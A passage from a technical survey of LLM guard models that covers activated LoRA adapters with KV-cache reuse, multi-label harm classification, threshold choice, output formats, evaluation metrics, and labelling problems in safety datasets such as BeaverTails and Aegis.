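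The base model can also reuse a cache that an activated adapter created. For example, an adapter can check a user's prompt for harm, and the base model can then answer without processing the prompt again. Several adapters can also share one cache, which saves the most computation when a system checks the same answer for several problems.

To reuse the keys and values already computed for a conversation, an activated adapter must receive its instructions after the conversation or learn them in training. Llama Guard's list of harm categories comes before the conversation, and adding such a list there would change the keys and values of everything after it.

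### Training, rank and accuracy

Each training example for an activated adapter consists of an input, the trigger and the desired output. The training software applies the base weights before the trigger and the adapted weights after it, and computes the loss only on the output. The adapter therefore learns to work with cached keys and values that were computed with the base weights.

Rajput tested ordinary LoRA adapters on the base model's cache without this preparation. With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the first word arrived after 30 milliseconds instead of 486, not counting the time to build the cache. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, although an adapter from a second training run lost only 0.8 points. On questions about a supplied text, F1 fell by 6.6 points with 2,000 tokens of context and by 4.5 with 8,000, but it didn't fall with 700. This approach could be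 acceptable for short conversations, but the loss is hard to predict.

Other researchers keep ordinary adapters and try to store less for each one. *LRAgent* (2026) describes a shared cache of base-model values plus a small low-rank cache for each adapter. The shared part is an approximation, because adapters change the inputs to later layers. *ForkKV* (2026) uses a similar split. With 1,024 numbers per token and a rank of 16, the adapter's part is 1/64 the size of the base part.

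Activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank than ordinary ones. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that an ordinary adapter can change the conversation's keys and values to make important information easy to find later. An activated adapter can't do that, so it has to learn queries that find the information in the base model's keys and values. A rank of 32 was enough in most of their experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-32 adapter on the query, key and value matrices has about 19 million weights, or 38 megabytes at two bytes each, so the higher rank adds little memory.

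To compare accuracy, they trained both kinds of adapter on seven randomly chosen tasks and four base models, trying several ranks and learning rates for each. Ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 points higher on average, and the median difference was zero. Individual results varied widely. On Llama 3.1 8B, activated LoRA beat ordinary LoRA 85% to 70% at classifying Bengali hate speech, but lost 35% to 86% at making small changes to Hindi sentences. Two of the seven tests had fewer than 20 questions. Neither method was consistently better, which is encouraging, but the data are too noisy to establish that they are equally accurate.

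On the three tasks that required free text, which are the relevant ones for a rewriter, ordinary LoRA averaged about 5 points higher than activated LoRA. Without the Hindi task, activated LoRA would have been about 2 points ahead. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, acknowledge that activated LoRA does slightly worse on more complex tasks, such as those with longer outputs.

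The best evidence for a guard is a test of jailbreak detection on Granite 3.2 8B, which compared an ordinary adapter with an activated one. Both had a rank of 32, and the 3,282 test prompts came from datasets that neither had trained on. The ordinary adapter caught 89.8% of the jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and the activated one caught 86.3% with a rate of 1.3%. The activated adapter therefore missed about a third more jailbreaks, although Greenewald and colleagues say there is very little difference.

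### How much time it saves

Greenewald and colleagues timed both kinds of adapter on seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. In each test, the base model wrote a 256-token answer, then one or five adapters each wrote a 16-token evaluation of it. With 250-token prompts, activated adapters finished 2 to 7 times faster than ordinary ones. With the longest prompts, they were over 20 times faster on most models, and up to 35 times faster. The activated adapters had a rank of 32 and the ordinary ones a rank of 8, which if anything helped the ordinary ones.

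To get these gains, a server has to detect when an adapter can reuse the base model's cache. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, divides the cache into blocks and labels each one with a code computed from its tokens, the blocks before it and the adapter in use. An ordinary adapter's codes never match the base model's, which correctly prevents reuse. Li and colleagues removed the adapter's identity from the codes for text before the trigger, so those blocks match the base model's.

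They tested Granite 3.2 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, Llama 3.3 70B on four, and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) on eight. Answers were again 256 tokens long and evaluations 16 tokens. With prompts of about 65,000 tokens, the adapter step was up to 58 times faster with activated adapters than with ordinary LoRA, and the first token arrived over 100 times sooner. With 1,024-token prompts, 84% of the activated adapters' input was already in the cache, compared with none for ordinary adapters.

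These are figures for a busy server. Li and colleagues sized their batches so that the longest requests would fill the cache. Ordinary adapters each need their own copy of every conversation, so other requests had to wait. Prefill was at most 45 times faster, and shorter queues account for the rest of the improvement in time to first token. Someone running a single conversation on their own computer wouldn't get the rest, because they would have no queue. The gain can also shrink if the server is too busy. When long requests arrived faster than the cache could hold them, the server overwrote blocks that the adapters would have reused.

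The 58-fold figure also excludes the time the base model takes to write its answer, and it assumes the adapter writes only 16 tokens. That is realistic for a classifier, but a rewriter spends much longer writing, so faster reading saves a smaller share of the total time. In Rajput's maths test, with prompts of about 655 tokens and answers of up to 160, the first token took 38 milliseconds and the complete answer took 2,787, so even instant reading would have saved little more than 1% of the total. For rewriting, activated LoRA is most useful when the conversation is long or the server has many users.

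### Serving many adapters at once

Batching is a separate problem when different users need different adapters. GPUs work efficiently when they process many requests together, because they can load each weight matrix once for the whole batch. Requests for different merged adapters can't share a batch this way.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, solved this by computing the two parts separately. The server computes Wx for the whole batch, then adds the appropriate BAx for each request. BAx takes much less computation than Wx, so batching Wx saves more work than handling BAx separately adds.

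S-LoRA keeps all adapters in main memory and copies only those needed for the current batch to the GPU. While that batch runs, it checks the waiting requests and starts loading the adapters they will need. On the GPU, adapters and KV caches share a pool of memory divided into equal pages, so space that one adapter frees can hold part of a conversation's KV cache. This let Sheng and colleagues serve thousands of adapters from one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, which then had only basic support for LoRA.

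Unmerged adapters slow down text generation. According to *EpiLoRA* (2026), one adapter adds 1.9 milliseconds of GPU time per token in a fast mode of vLLM on an H100. The EpiLoRA system reduces this to 0.4 milliseconds, which still leaves it 9–14% slower than a model without an adapter. Switching between a few adapters seems to add little further delay. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports no significant slowdown from switching among three adapters on Qwen3-8B.

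### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Activated LoRA can check a completed answer with little computation. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) presents ToRA, which uses the cache to check each token as it appears. ToRA puts rank-8 adapters in the top 14 of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers. At each step, the model computes the next token without the adapters and a harm score with them. The harm check uses the base model's stored keys and values for earlier tokens and discards its own, so it doesn't need a second cache.

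When a model serves one user, it spends most of each step loading weights from memory, which leaves some of the GPU's computing power unused. Zibakhsh and colleagues wrote GPU code that loads each shared weight once for both calculations. They compared ToRA with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard of the same size, and with SingProbe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The delays below are for an RTX A6000 GPU with about 2,000 tokens of context, and the detection rates are at thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe validation responses.

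| Method | Added time per token | Unsafe responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| ToRA | 3.5% | 83.6% |
| SingProbe | 1.6% | 71.8% |

Sharing the cache didn't reduce accuracy. On complete responses, a version of ToRA that used the base model's cache had an F1 of 81.4, and a comparable version with its own cache had 81.2. Unlike Rajput's adapters, ToRA was trained with the shared cache. The low overhead may not carry over to a busy server, which has less spare computing power, and the accuracy results come from a single very small model. ToRA produces only a score, so rewriting would need another adapter.

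Detection can reuse the cache without any adapter. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a method that checks for harm by adding about a dozen short test phrases to the cached conversation, one at a time. The added computation depends mainly on the phrases' length.

### When the cache can't help

Like LoRA-Guard, activated LoRA requires access to the model's weights, unless the company that runs the model offers this kind of training as a service. The adapter also has to belong to the model that generated the answer, as Campbell and colleagues point out. If Granite checks an answer from Llama, it can't use Llama's stored keys and values because the two models have different weights. Granite has to process the whole conversation once, but several activated adapters can then share the result.

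Even with the right model, the cache has to be on the machine that runs the adapter. Large services spread requests over many machines, so a follow-up request may go to one that has not processed the conversation. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* documentation describes a way to send each request to a machine that already holds both the adapter and the matching cache.

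## How does detecting several risks at once differ from choosing one category?

A single message can threaten a neighbour, insult her religion and publish her address. A single-category classifier can label the message only as violence, hate or a privacy violation, so it leaves the other two harms unreported. A multi-label classifier makes a separate decision about each category, so it can report any, all or none of them. The two kinds of classifier also turn scores into probabilities differently.

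### Shared and separate probabilities

Suppose the last layer of a guard gives a message a score of 2.0 for violence, 1.5 for hate and −3.0 for privacy. A single-category classifier converts these scores with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

A multi-label classifier applies the sigmoid function to each score on its own:

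p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_i))

| | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Hate | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Privacy | −3.0 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The softmax classifier picks violence. With a threshold of 0.5, the sigmoid classifier reports violence and hate.

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so evidence for one category counts against the others. If the hate score rises from 1.5 to 3.0, the softmax probability of violence falls from 0.62 to 0.27, although the threat is as violent as before. The sigmoid probability of violence stays at 0.88. Lowering the softmax threshold can still miss harms. With a threshold of 0.3, the guard would report nothing for a text with four equally strong harms, because each would get at most 0.25.

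Softmax also handles harmless text poorly, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Lowering each of the scores above by 6 gives −4.0, −4.5 and −9.0, but the softmax outputs are still 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004. The sigmoid outputs are all below 0.02. A single-category classifier therefore needs an extra category for "none of these".

Softmax works well when the answers exclude one another, as "safe" and "unsafe" do. With two options, the softmax probability of one equals the sigmoid of its score minus the other's. GLiGuard, a small guard built by Zaratiana and colleagues, uses softmax to choose between safe and unsafe, and sigmoids for 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies.

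Allowing several categories at once also makes the number of possible answers grow quickly. With 14 categories, a single-category classifier has 15 possible answers, including "none", while a multi-label classifier has 2¹⁴, or 16,384. The multi-label classifier needs only 14 outputs if it decides on each category separately. A developer could in principle treat each combination as a class and use softmax, but most combinations would have no examples. LoRA-Guard's dataset, BeaverTails-30k, has 27,186 examples outside its test set, which is fewer than two per combination on average.

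### Training for several labels

The usual multi-label loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over the categories. Let y_i be 1 if category i applies to the text and 0 if it doesn't:

L = −Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

If violence and hate are the correct labels for the example above, the three terms are 0.13, 0.20 and 0.05. The gradient for each score is p_i − y_i, so training pushes the violence score up with a strength of 0.12, the hate score up with 0.18 and the privacy score down with 0.05.

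This works only if the labels are complete. Suppose the annotator recorded violence and left out hate. The loss then pushes the hate score down with a strength of 0.82, by far the largest correction of the three, and the guard learns to miss additional harms. GLiGuard has this weakness because Zaratiana and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign only one of the 14 harm categories to each unsafe sample. GLiGuard can report several harms, but none of its training examples were labeled with more than one. Zaratiana and colleagues describe these labels as weak supervision and don't use them in their main benchmarks.

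Rare categories need another adjustment. If a category applies to 2% of texts, there are 49 negative examples for every positive one. A guard can then get a low loss by giving every text a probability of about 0.02. Elesedy and colleagues therefore multiply the positive term of the loss by the ratio of negatives to positives, here 49, so that both groups count equally.

However, weighting positive examples more heavily means the output no longer estimates a probability. If a text has a 10% chance of belonging to the category and the weight is 49, the ideal output is 49 × 0.1 / (49 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 then flags every text with more than a 2% chance. That may suit a category such as child abuse, but it will produce many false alarms for profanity.

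LoRA-Guard's complete loss has 15 terms, one for the safe/unsafe output and one for each category:

L = ½ L_unsafe + (1/28) Σ_i L_i

Each term in the loss is a binary cross-entropy with its own weight for positive examples. The safe/unsafe output gets half the total weight, 14 times as much as any single category. This is sensible because the overall verdict determines whether the system acts.

Elesedy and colleagues found that the category outputs had lower AUPRC than the safe/unsafe output, and took this as a reason to keep the safe/unsafe output separate. But AUPRC tends to be lower for rare labels even when a guard ranks texts at random, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, and false alarms are a better reason for the separate output.

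### Thresholds and false alarms

A multi-label guard can have a different threshold for each category. If its outputs are true probabilities, the best threshold follows from the cost of each kind of mistake. Flagging a text is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

When both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a text about child abuse is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it falls to 0.05. If a false alarm for profanity is three times as bad as a miss, it rises to 0.75. Weighted training shifts these values. For the category with a weight of 49, a threshold of 0.05 on the true probability corresponds to 0.72 on the guard's output. (Outputs can also be miscalibrated for other reasons.)

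Developers rarely set thresholds this way. Elesedy et al. and Zaratiana et al. use 0.5 throughout. Astroware's model card, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, specifies a single threshold of 0.65 for all 29 categories of a guard that screens user prompts. One reason may be a shortage of data. If a rare category has 20 positive validation examples, each one changes recall by five percentage points, so chance may strongly affect which threshold looks best.

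In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) measured a related effect with a guard for responses. Choosing a separate threshold for each of six benchmarks raised the average F1 by about three points, the same kind of inflation as in Qwen3Guard's headline average. They instead chose one pair of thresholds for all six, though on the test data. When they chose the pair on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, average F1 was 83.3 instead of 83.6. Overfitting is much more likely with fourteen thresholds, some of them based on a handful of examples, than with two thresholds chosen on 12,347 responses.

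Every additional category is also another chance to flag a harmless text. If 14 checks each have a false-positive rate of 2% and make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless texts with at least one flag is

1 − 0.98¹⁴ = 0.25

If the 14 checks were independent, each would need a false-positive rate of 0.37% to keep the total at 5%. Real checks are not independent. With a false-positive rate of 2% each, the total would be 2% if all 14 made their mistakes on the same texts and 28% if no two made a mistake on the same text.

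LoRA-Guard's 14 category outputs have false-positive rates between 1% and 15%. If the mistakes were independent, and the same rates held on harmless texts, 59% of those texts would be flagged by at least one category. The actual figure is probably lower, partly because the published rates include harmful texts that the guard put in the wrong category. Still, the separate safe/unsafe output flags only 15% of harmless texts, so an operator is better off using that output to decide whether a text is harmful and using the categories to describe the texts it flags.

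Zaratiana and colleagues compared the F1 scores of GLiGuard's safe/unsafe output alone with those of a rule that also counts a text as unsafe if any harm category applies.

| Test set | Safe/unsafe output alone | With harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests prompts | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench prompts | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Average of five prompt sets | 87.0 | 87.7 |
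| HarmBench responses | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| XSTest responses | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| Average of four response sets | 82.7 | 82.7 |

The category rule helps on test sets of mostly clearly harmful prompts, which contain few harmless texts to flag by mistake. It hurts on OpenAI's moderation set, which has many borderline cases. The developers adopted the rule after seeing these results, so part of the 0.7-point gain on prompts may be luck. The rule brought no average gain on responses, which matter more for rewriting.

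Long texts also increase the number of checks. HaloGuard 1.0 divides a long prompt into overlapping windows of 1,200 tokens, starting a new one every 256 tokens, and flags the whole prompt if any window is unsafe. A prompt of 3,500 tokens has ten windows and so ten chances of a false alarm, though many of the mistakes will coincide because the windows overlap. HaloGuard 2.0 checks a response after every token. It stops the response only if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, to prevent isolated spikes from stopping harmless answers.

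### Categories that overlap or depend on each other

Many category lists overlap. GLiGuard has one category for exposing personal information, such as addresses, and another for violating privacy, for example by doxxing. Publishing a neighbour's address fits both. IBM's model card for *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* lists eight specific risks under an umbrella category called "harm".

Overlapping categories can lead a softmax classifier to the wrong answer. Suppose the two privacy categories each have a score of 2.0 and fraud has 2.3. The probabilities are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, so the classifier picks fraud, even though the privacy categories total 0.60. Sigmoids avoid this by reporting all three. But one privacy problem then appears in the results as two, which can mislead an operator who counts harms or calls a separate rewriter for each.

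Categories can also depend on each other without overlapping. Separate sigmoids can capture some of this dependence because they all use the same internal state, so a guard can learn that hate often accompanies violence. But the guard makes each final decision separately, which can produce combinations that make no sense. For example, a message might have a 60% chance of being a real threat, in which case both violence and harassment apply, and a 40% chance of being a joke, in which case neither does. Both outputs should be 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5 for violence and 0.7 for harassment, the guard reports only violence, which is wrong whether the message is a threat or a joke.

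Software can handle some dependencies between labels with a simple rule, such as adding the umbrella category whenever a specific one applies. For the rest, the model needs to produce its labels in sequence so that each decision can depend on the earlier ones. Guard models that write out a list of categories do this.

### Five output formats

The output format determines much of the computation required. The table gives rough token counts for a guard with 14 categories checking a 1,000-token conversation that contains two harms. It assumes 4 tokens for each category's name and 50 for its definition, and leaves out the fixed instructions.

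| Format | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head with one score per category | 1,000 | 0 |
| Generated list of categories | 1,056 | about 30 |
| One yes/no question per category | 14,700, or 1,700 with a shared cache | 14 |
| Verdict and one main category | 1,056 | about 10 |
| Encoder that reads the category names | 1,070 | 0 |

LoRA-Guard uses a classification head, which takes the least compute of the formats and gives a score for every category, so an operator can set a threshold for each one. The categories are numbered outputs, and their names are not part of the model's input. A new kind of harm has no output of its own, although the safe/unsafe output may still flag it. The outputs can also contradict each other. The verdict can be "safe" while the score for violence is above its threshold, so the developer has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

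In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Gemma 3 4B to moderate text in ten Indian languages and English. The prompt lists 23 categories, and the model generates JSON containing a verdict on the user's message, a verdict on the response if there is one, and a comma-separated list of the violated categories.

The model can list any number of categories, and each can depend on the ones before it. But the list comes without scores, so an operator can't lower the threshold for one category. Word probabilities are a poor substitute for scores, because the probability of writing "violence" second depends on which category came first. The model may also stop after one category when three apply.

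Bramhecha and colleagues limit the output to 64 tokens and count any answer that their software can't parse as an error, so if a long list of risks ran into the limit, even a correct verdict would be counted as wrong. Their main results cover only the two verdicts, with average F1 scores of 0.880 for prompts and 0.885 for responses, and don't establish how accurate the lists are.

IndicGuard also reportedly never flagged a safe prompt in XSTest, a benchmark that contrasts harmless prompts that sound dangerous with harmful ones. That claim is hard to accept because the published percentages fit a test of 450 prompts in which only one counted as safe.

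Granite Guardian is given a separate two-option question for each risk category. A softmax over two options is equivalent to a sigmoid, so this amounts to using a separate sigmoid for each category, and a higher score for one category doesn't lower the others.

Checking all eight risks and the umbrella category takes nine calls, but the basic prompt template puts the definition after the text, so the calls can share a KV cache.

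Separate calls can return contradictory answers, such as "Yes" for violence and "No" for harm in general. IBM's sample code also has a third result, "Failed", for when the model's first word is neither "Yes" nor "No". The application then has to treat the text as safe, treat it as unsafe or ask again. With nine calls per text, failures would come up regularly even if each call rarely failed.

HaloGuard 1.0 writes two lines, one with the verdict "safe" or "unsafe" and one with a single main category or "none". This format is quick and easy to read in a log, and it suits a system that can apply only one response to each text. But if the message to the neighbour is labelled "violence", a rewriter that specialises in violence may remove the threat and leave the address.

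The technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the model as multi-label because it may write more than one category when a prompt involves several risks. But each training example has one main label, and the prompt on the model card asks for a single category. This training and prompt do little to encourage the model to name a second harm. A separate field records whether the prompt uses a jailbreak or an injected instruction, so the attack method doesn't replace the harm category.

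The verdict and category can also conflict. In Astroware's sample code, the official label is "unsafe" only if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.65, but the model writes its two lines by choosing the most likely word at each step. If the probability is 0.6, the label is "safe", but the written answer will normally be "unsafe" and include a category. How an application treats the prompt then depends on which field it reads.

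HaloGuard 2.0 classifies a response as safe or unsafe, without identifying the category of harm. It scores the response after each token, and Lenin and colleagues point out that writing a label every time would multiply the computation by the label's length, so they replaced the written label with a small output layer. A system that combined HaloGuard 2.0 with several specialised rewriters would need another classifier to choose among them.

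GLiGuard takes the category names as input along with the text, with a special marker before each name. It is an encoder, a model that processes the whole input at once and does not generate text. Unlike in a chat model, each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The final vector of the marker before "violence" therefore reflects both the text and the other category names, and a small network turns that vector into a score. During training, the developers shuffled the categories at every step and randomly dropped 15% of them so that the model would work with different lists.

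*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses a similar design with 996 labels on three levels, from 16 broad categories down to 854 narrow ones. Each label needs a marker and at least one token for its name, so the full list would take up at least 1,992 tokens, but the training settings limit the whole input to 1,024. An operator therefore has to choose part of the list or run the model several times.

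Encoders are fast, but the size of their advantage depends on the comparison. For texts of 1,024 tokens, Zaratiana and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds for GLiGuard and 486 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which they ran with a general-purpose library. Stepanov and Smechov ran Qwen3Guard-8B with vLLM, which is built for speed, and measured 91 milliseconds, compared with 29 for GLiGuard. In that test, however, Qwen3Guard processed more texts per second, 65 compared with GLiGuard's 43.

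Only the smallest Opir model, which gives no categories, responds at least ten times faster than the strongest generative guard Stepanov and Smechov tested, although they claim that all the Opir models do. They report 26 milliseconds for the largest Opir model and 98 for that guard, which makes the Opir model less than four times faster.

GLiGuard's errors often come from individual words. It labelled "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. It can also make mistakes when no category reaches 0.5, because it then returns the one with the highest score. If "benign" scores 0.30 and violence scores 0.35, the guard returns violence, and the combined rule marks the text as unsafe. Because GLiGuard reads the category names, operators should also be able to add categories, but Zaratiana and colleagues leave broader tests of other category lists to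 future work.

### How to measure a set of labels

When a text can have several labels, a prediction can be partly right. Consider a guard with three categories and these invented results.

| Text | Correct labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | violence, hate | violence |
| 2 | violence, privacy | violence, privacy |
| 3 | none | hate |

The guard makes nine decisions, one for each category and text. It correctly finds a harm three times, misses hate in the first text and wrongly reports it in the third. There are four common ways to score this:

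- **Micro F1** pools all the decisions. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/4, so micro F1 is 0.75.
- **Macro F1** is the average of the F1 scores for the categories. Violence and privacy each score 1 and hate scores 0, so macro F1 is 0.67.
- **Exact match** is the share of texts whose complete set of labels is correct. Only the second text qualifies, which gives 0.33.
- **Hamming loss** is the share of individual decisions that are wrong, here 2/9, or 0.22. Lower is better.

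The measures diverge when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose the test also includes 97 texts that involve only violence, and the guard labels all of them correctly. Micro F1 rises to 0.99, exact match rises to 0.98, and Hamming loss falls below 0.01. Only macro F1, which stays at 0.67, still reflects the guard's failure to detect any hate.

Hamming loss can make a poor guard look especially good. If there are 14 categories and the average text has one label, a guard that never reports anything has a Hamming loss of only 0.07. Exact match is too strict, because it scores a prediction with two of three harms the same as one with none. Macro F1 can be unstable, since a category with five test examples counts as much as one with five thousand. If a category never appears in the test labels or the predictions, its F1 is zero divided by zero. Software often records this as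 0, which lowers the average even though the guard made no errors on that category.

"Macro" also has more than one meaning in this field. Zaratiana and colleagues average the F1 scores for harmful and harmless text, while Lenin and colleagues average over six benchmarks. Neither figure measures how well a guard identifies categories. Stepanov and Smechov do test categories, and they report an average "macro accuracy" of 0.54 for their largest model on 17 test sets, but that term has no standard definition for multi-label data. A score of 0.54 would be respectable if it counted exact matches, but if it were the share of individual decisions that were correct, it would be worse than the score of a guard that never reported anything.

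## Where do the category labels come from, and which harms are hardest to detect?

A guard learns its harm categories from texts that people or other language models have labelled. The same labelling effort usually supplies the test set, so a labelling mistake or a vague category definition affects both what the guard learns and how well it scores on the test.

### Four labelled collections

Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard on BeaverTails-30k, which contains 30,207 pairs of prompts and responses. The dataset's creators took 7,774 prompts from an earlier red-teaming dataset and used Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, to write several responses to each. Crowdworkers then assigned each pair any number of 14 harm categories, and a pair counts as harmful if it has at least one. Some pairs appear more than once with labels from different crowdworkers, and these labels sometimes conflict.

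In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) built NVIDIA's Aegis dataset from prompts in Anthropic's public harmlessness data and responses they generated with a Mistral model. Twelve annotators labelled 26,541 examples, with at least three annotations per example. The labels cover 13 main categories, nine rarer ones, and "Needs Caution" for ambiguous texts. Annotators judged each conversation as a whole, so a violence label doesn't show whether the user or the assistant introduced the violence, which is a drawback for training a guard model to check responses.

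Aegis 2.0, the successor, has 33,416 rows. Each contains a prompt and a response with separate safe/unsafe labels, but only one list of categories for the row. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that people had labelled every prompt, but only 4,682 of the 30,007 responses in the training data.

PKU-SafeRLHF, made by some of the same people as BeaverTails, focuses on detailed assessment of harm in responses. In the comparison by Zaratiana and colleagues, all six guards from other developers scored 15 to 26 F1 points lower on it than on BeaverTails. Their own GLiGuard scored 84.5, slightly higher than on BeaverTails, while WildGuard scored 64.2. The gap between these two guards is odd because GLiGuard learned its safe/unsafe labels from WildGuard's training data.

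### How often does one text have several labels?

The published counts for these collections give little idea of how often categories overlap. In one Aegis example, a user asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught, and annotators labeled it as both illegal weapons and criminal planning. But the counts for all the Aegis labels, including "Safe" and "Needs Caution", add up to 26,133, less than the number of examples, so the table seems to include at most one label per text, which would hide any overlap.

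In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) asked trained annotators at Microsoft to write 1,250 prompts, sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, and had people label the prompts and responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The 854 harmful prompts have 854 category labels in total, so each has exactly one. The 141 harmful responses have 146 labels, so at most five have more than one.

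That is a weak argument for single-category classification, because the annotators wrote the prompts to fit the category definitions, and a real user has no reason to keep to one harm at a time. Four broad categories also leave less room for overlap than 14 narrower ones. BeaverTails would be better for measuring overlap, since its crowdworkers judged each category separately, but Elesedy and colleagues count its pairs, not its labels.

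### The same text under different lists

Whether a text has one harm or several also depends on the category list. Llama Guard's original list puts violence and hate in one category, while Aegis separates them and adds a third category for threats. The table applies four lists to short examples. Aegis's annotators assigned its labels for the bomb request, and the other labels are interpretations based on the category names and definitions.

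| Text | BeaverTails | Aegis | GLiGuard | Microsoft study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to ship a bomb | Violence; weapons; perhaps terrorism | Illegal weapons; criminal planning | Violence and weapons | Violence |
| A threat to hurt a neighbour because of her religion | Hate speech; violence | Hate; violence; threat | Hate; violence | Hate; violence |
| Tips on laundering money | Financial crime | Criminal planning | Non-violent crime | None |
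| A friendly message full of swear words | Hate speech and offensive language | Profanity | None | None |

The money-laundering tips are harmful under three lists and safe under the fourth. BeaverTails puts a friendly but vulgar message in the same category as racial hatred, because its definition of hate speech also includes crude language. A model that specialised in rewriting hate speech would then receive messages whose only fault is swearing.

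Differences like these make it hard to combine datasets, because renaming a category can't recover a distinction that the original annotators never made. If one dataset puts sexual content about adults and about children in a single category, as Llama Guard's list does, someone has to reread and relabel those texts before a developer can use them to train a guard that separates the two.

### Do annotators agree, and does the test set repeat the training set?

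Ghosh and colleagues report that their annotators agreed about 74% of the time, and the reported figure for Aegis 2.0 is the same. How good that is depends on what the annotators had to agree on. If they only chose between "safe" and "unsafe", and each was equally common, they would agree half the time by guessing, and 74% would be a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. If they had to choose the same one of 15 labels, guessing at the published frequencies would produce agreement only 20% of the time, and kappa would be 0.68.

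An overall figure also doesn't show how often annotators agree within each category. They could agree almost perfectly on weapons and hardly at all on harassment, and the average might still be 74%. A developer who sees a low score for harassment needs to know how often people agree on that category to tell whether the guard is poor or the labels are inconsistent.

Alderete and colleagues' audit of Aegis 2.0 provides more direct evidence of inconsistent labels. The Fiddler AI team wanted to use the dataset to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, and first checked the released files for repeated prompts. Of the 1,964 test rows, 219 share a prompt with the training data, and 34 of those have a different safe/unsafe label there. Within the training data, 165 prompts appear with both labels.

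The overlap between training and test data can inflate scores only slightly here, even if a model memorizes the answers. A guard that memorized every training label would get 185 of the 219 repeated rows right, or 84%. This would not help a guard that was 85% accurate on new prompts, and it would raise the overall score of one that was 70% accurate by less than two points.

The conflicting labels are more troubling than the overlap. Prompts that appeared in both sets had conflicting labels 15.5% of the time. If label errors were independent and equally likely in both sets, about 8.5% of these labels would be wrong, and even a perfect guard would score only about 91.5% on those rows. The repeated prompts may be unusual, though. Zaratiana and colleagues found that Aegis 2.0 includes fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had marked as unsafe because of the surrounding conversation.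 Both labels could be right if the same fragment came from two different conversations, but a guard given only the fragment lacks the context to determine which label applies.

Alderete and colleagues removed the repeated rows from the test set, along with 36 rows whose text the publisher had withheld, leaving 1,709. They reported the overlap to the dataset's maintainers in September 2026. Published scores on the full test set still include the overlapping rows.

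### Which categories score lowest?

Elesedy and colleagues measured how well LoRA-Guard detects each of the 14 BeaverTails categories. The main metric is AUPRC, and each figure is the median of three training runs.

| Category | AUPRC, 1B model | AUPRC, 8B model | False-positive rate, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.87 | 0.87 | 4% |
| Child abuse | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1% |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 0.84 | 0.85 | 12% |
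| Discrimination, stereotypes, injustice | 0.81 | 0.81 | 7% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 0.80 | 0.78 | 6% |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | 0.77 | 0.77 | 5% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 0.74 | 0.72 | 12% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 0.70 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Animal abuse | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2% |
| Self-harm | 0.69 | 0.70 | 2% |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | 0.68 | 0.68 | 2% |
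| Controversial topics, politics | 0.54 | 0.47 | 8% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 0.27 | 0.32 | 2% |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws or safety | 0.17 | 0.24 | 8% |

Most categories score between 0.68 and 0.87, and three score far lower. Increasing the base model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raises the average over all 14 categories only from 0.67 to 0.68. Some scores also vary widely between runs. With the 8-billion version, the best and worst runs differed by 0.18 on self-harm and 0.17 on terrorism, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable.

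Bramhecha and colleagues divide IndicGuard's results more coarsely, into three kinds of content. Averaged over 11 languages, its F1 on responses was 0.936 for jailbreaks, 0.869 for general harms, and 0.825 for "culture-adaptive" content, which covers topics such as religion and caste. Translation errors don't seem to be the main reason for the lower culture-adaptive score. The team translated most of the data by machine, but they describe the culture-adaptive material as mainly Hindi in the original, and on prompts of this kind the guard scored 0.849 in Hindi, slightly below the 11-language average of 0.852.

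The Microsoft study can be used to compare prompts and responses in each category. Hu, Wei and Atluri had GPT-5 grade each text for all four harms using a written rubric. The F1 scores below are calculated from their published counts and rates.

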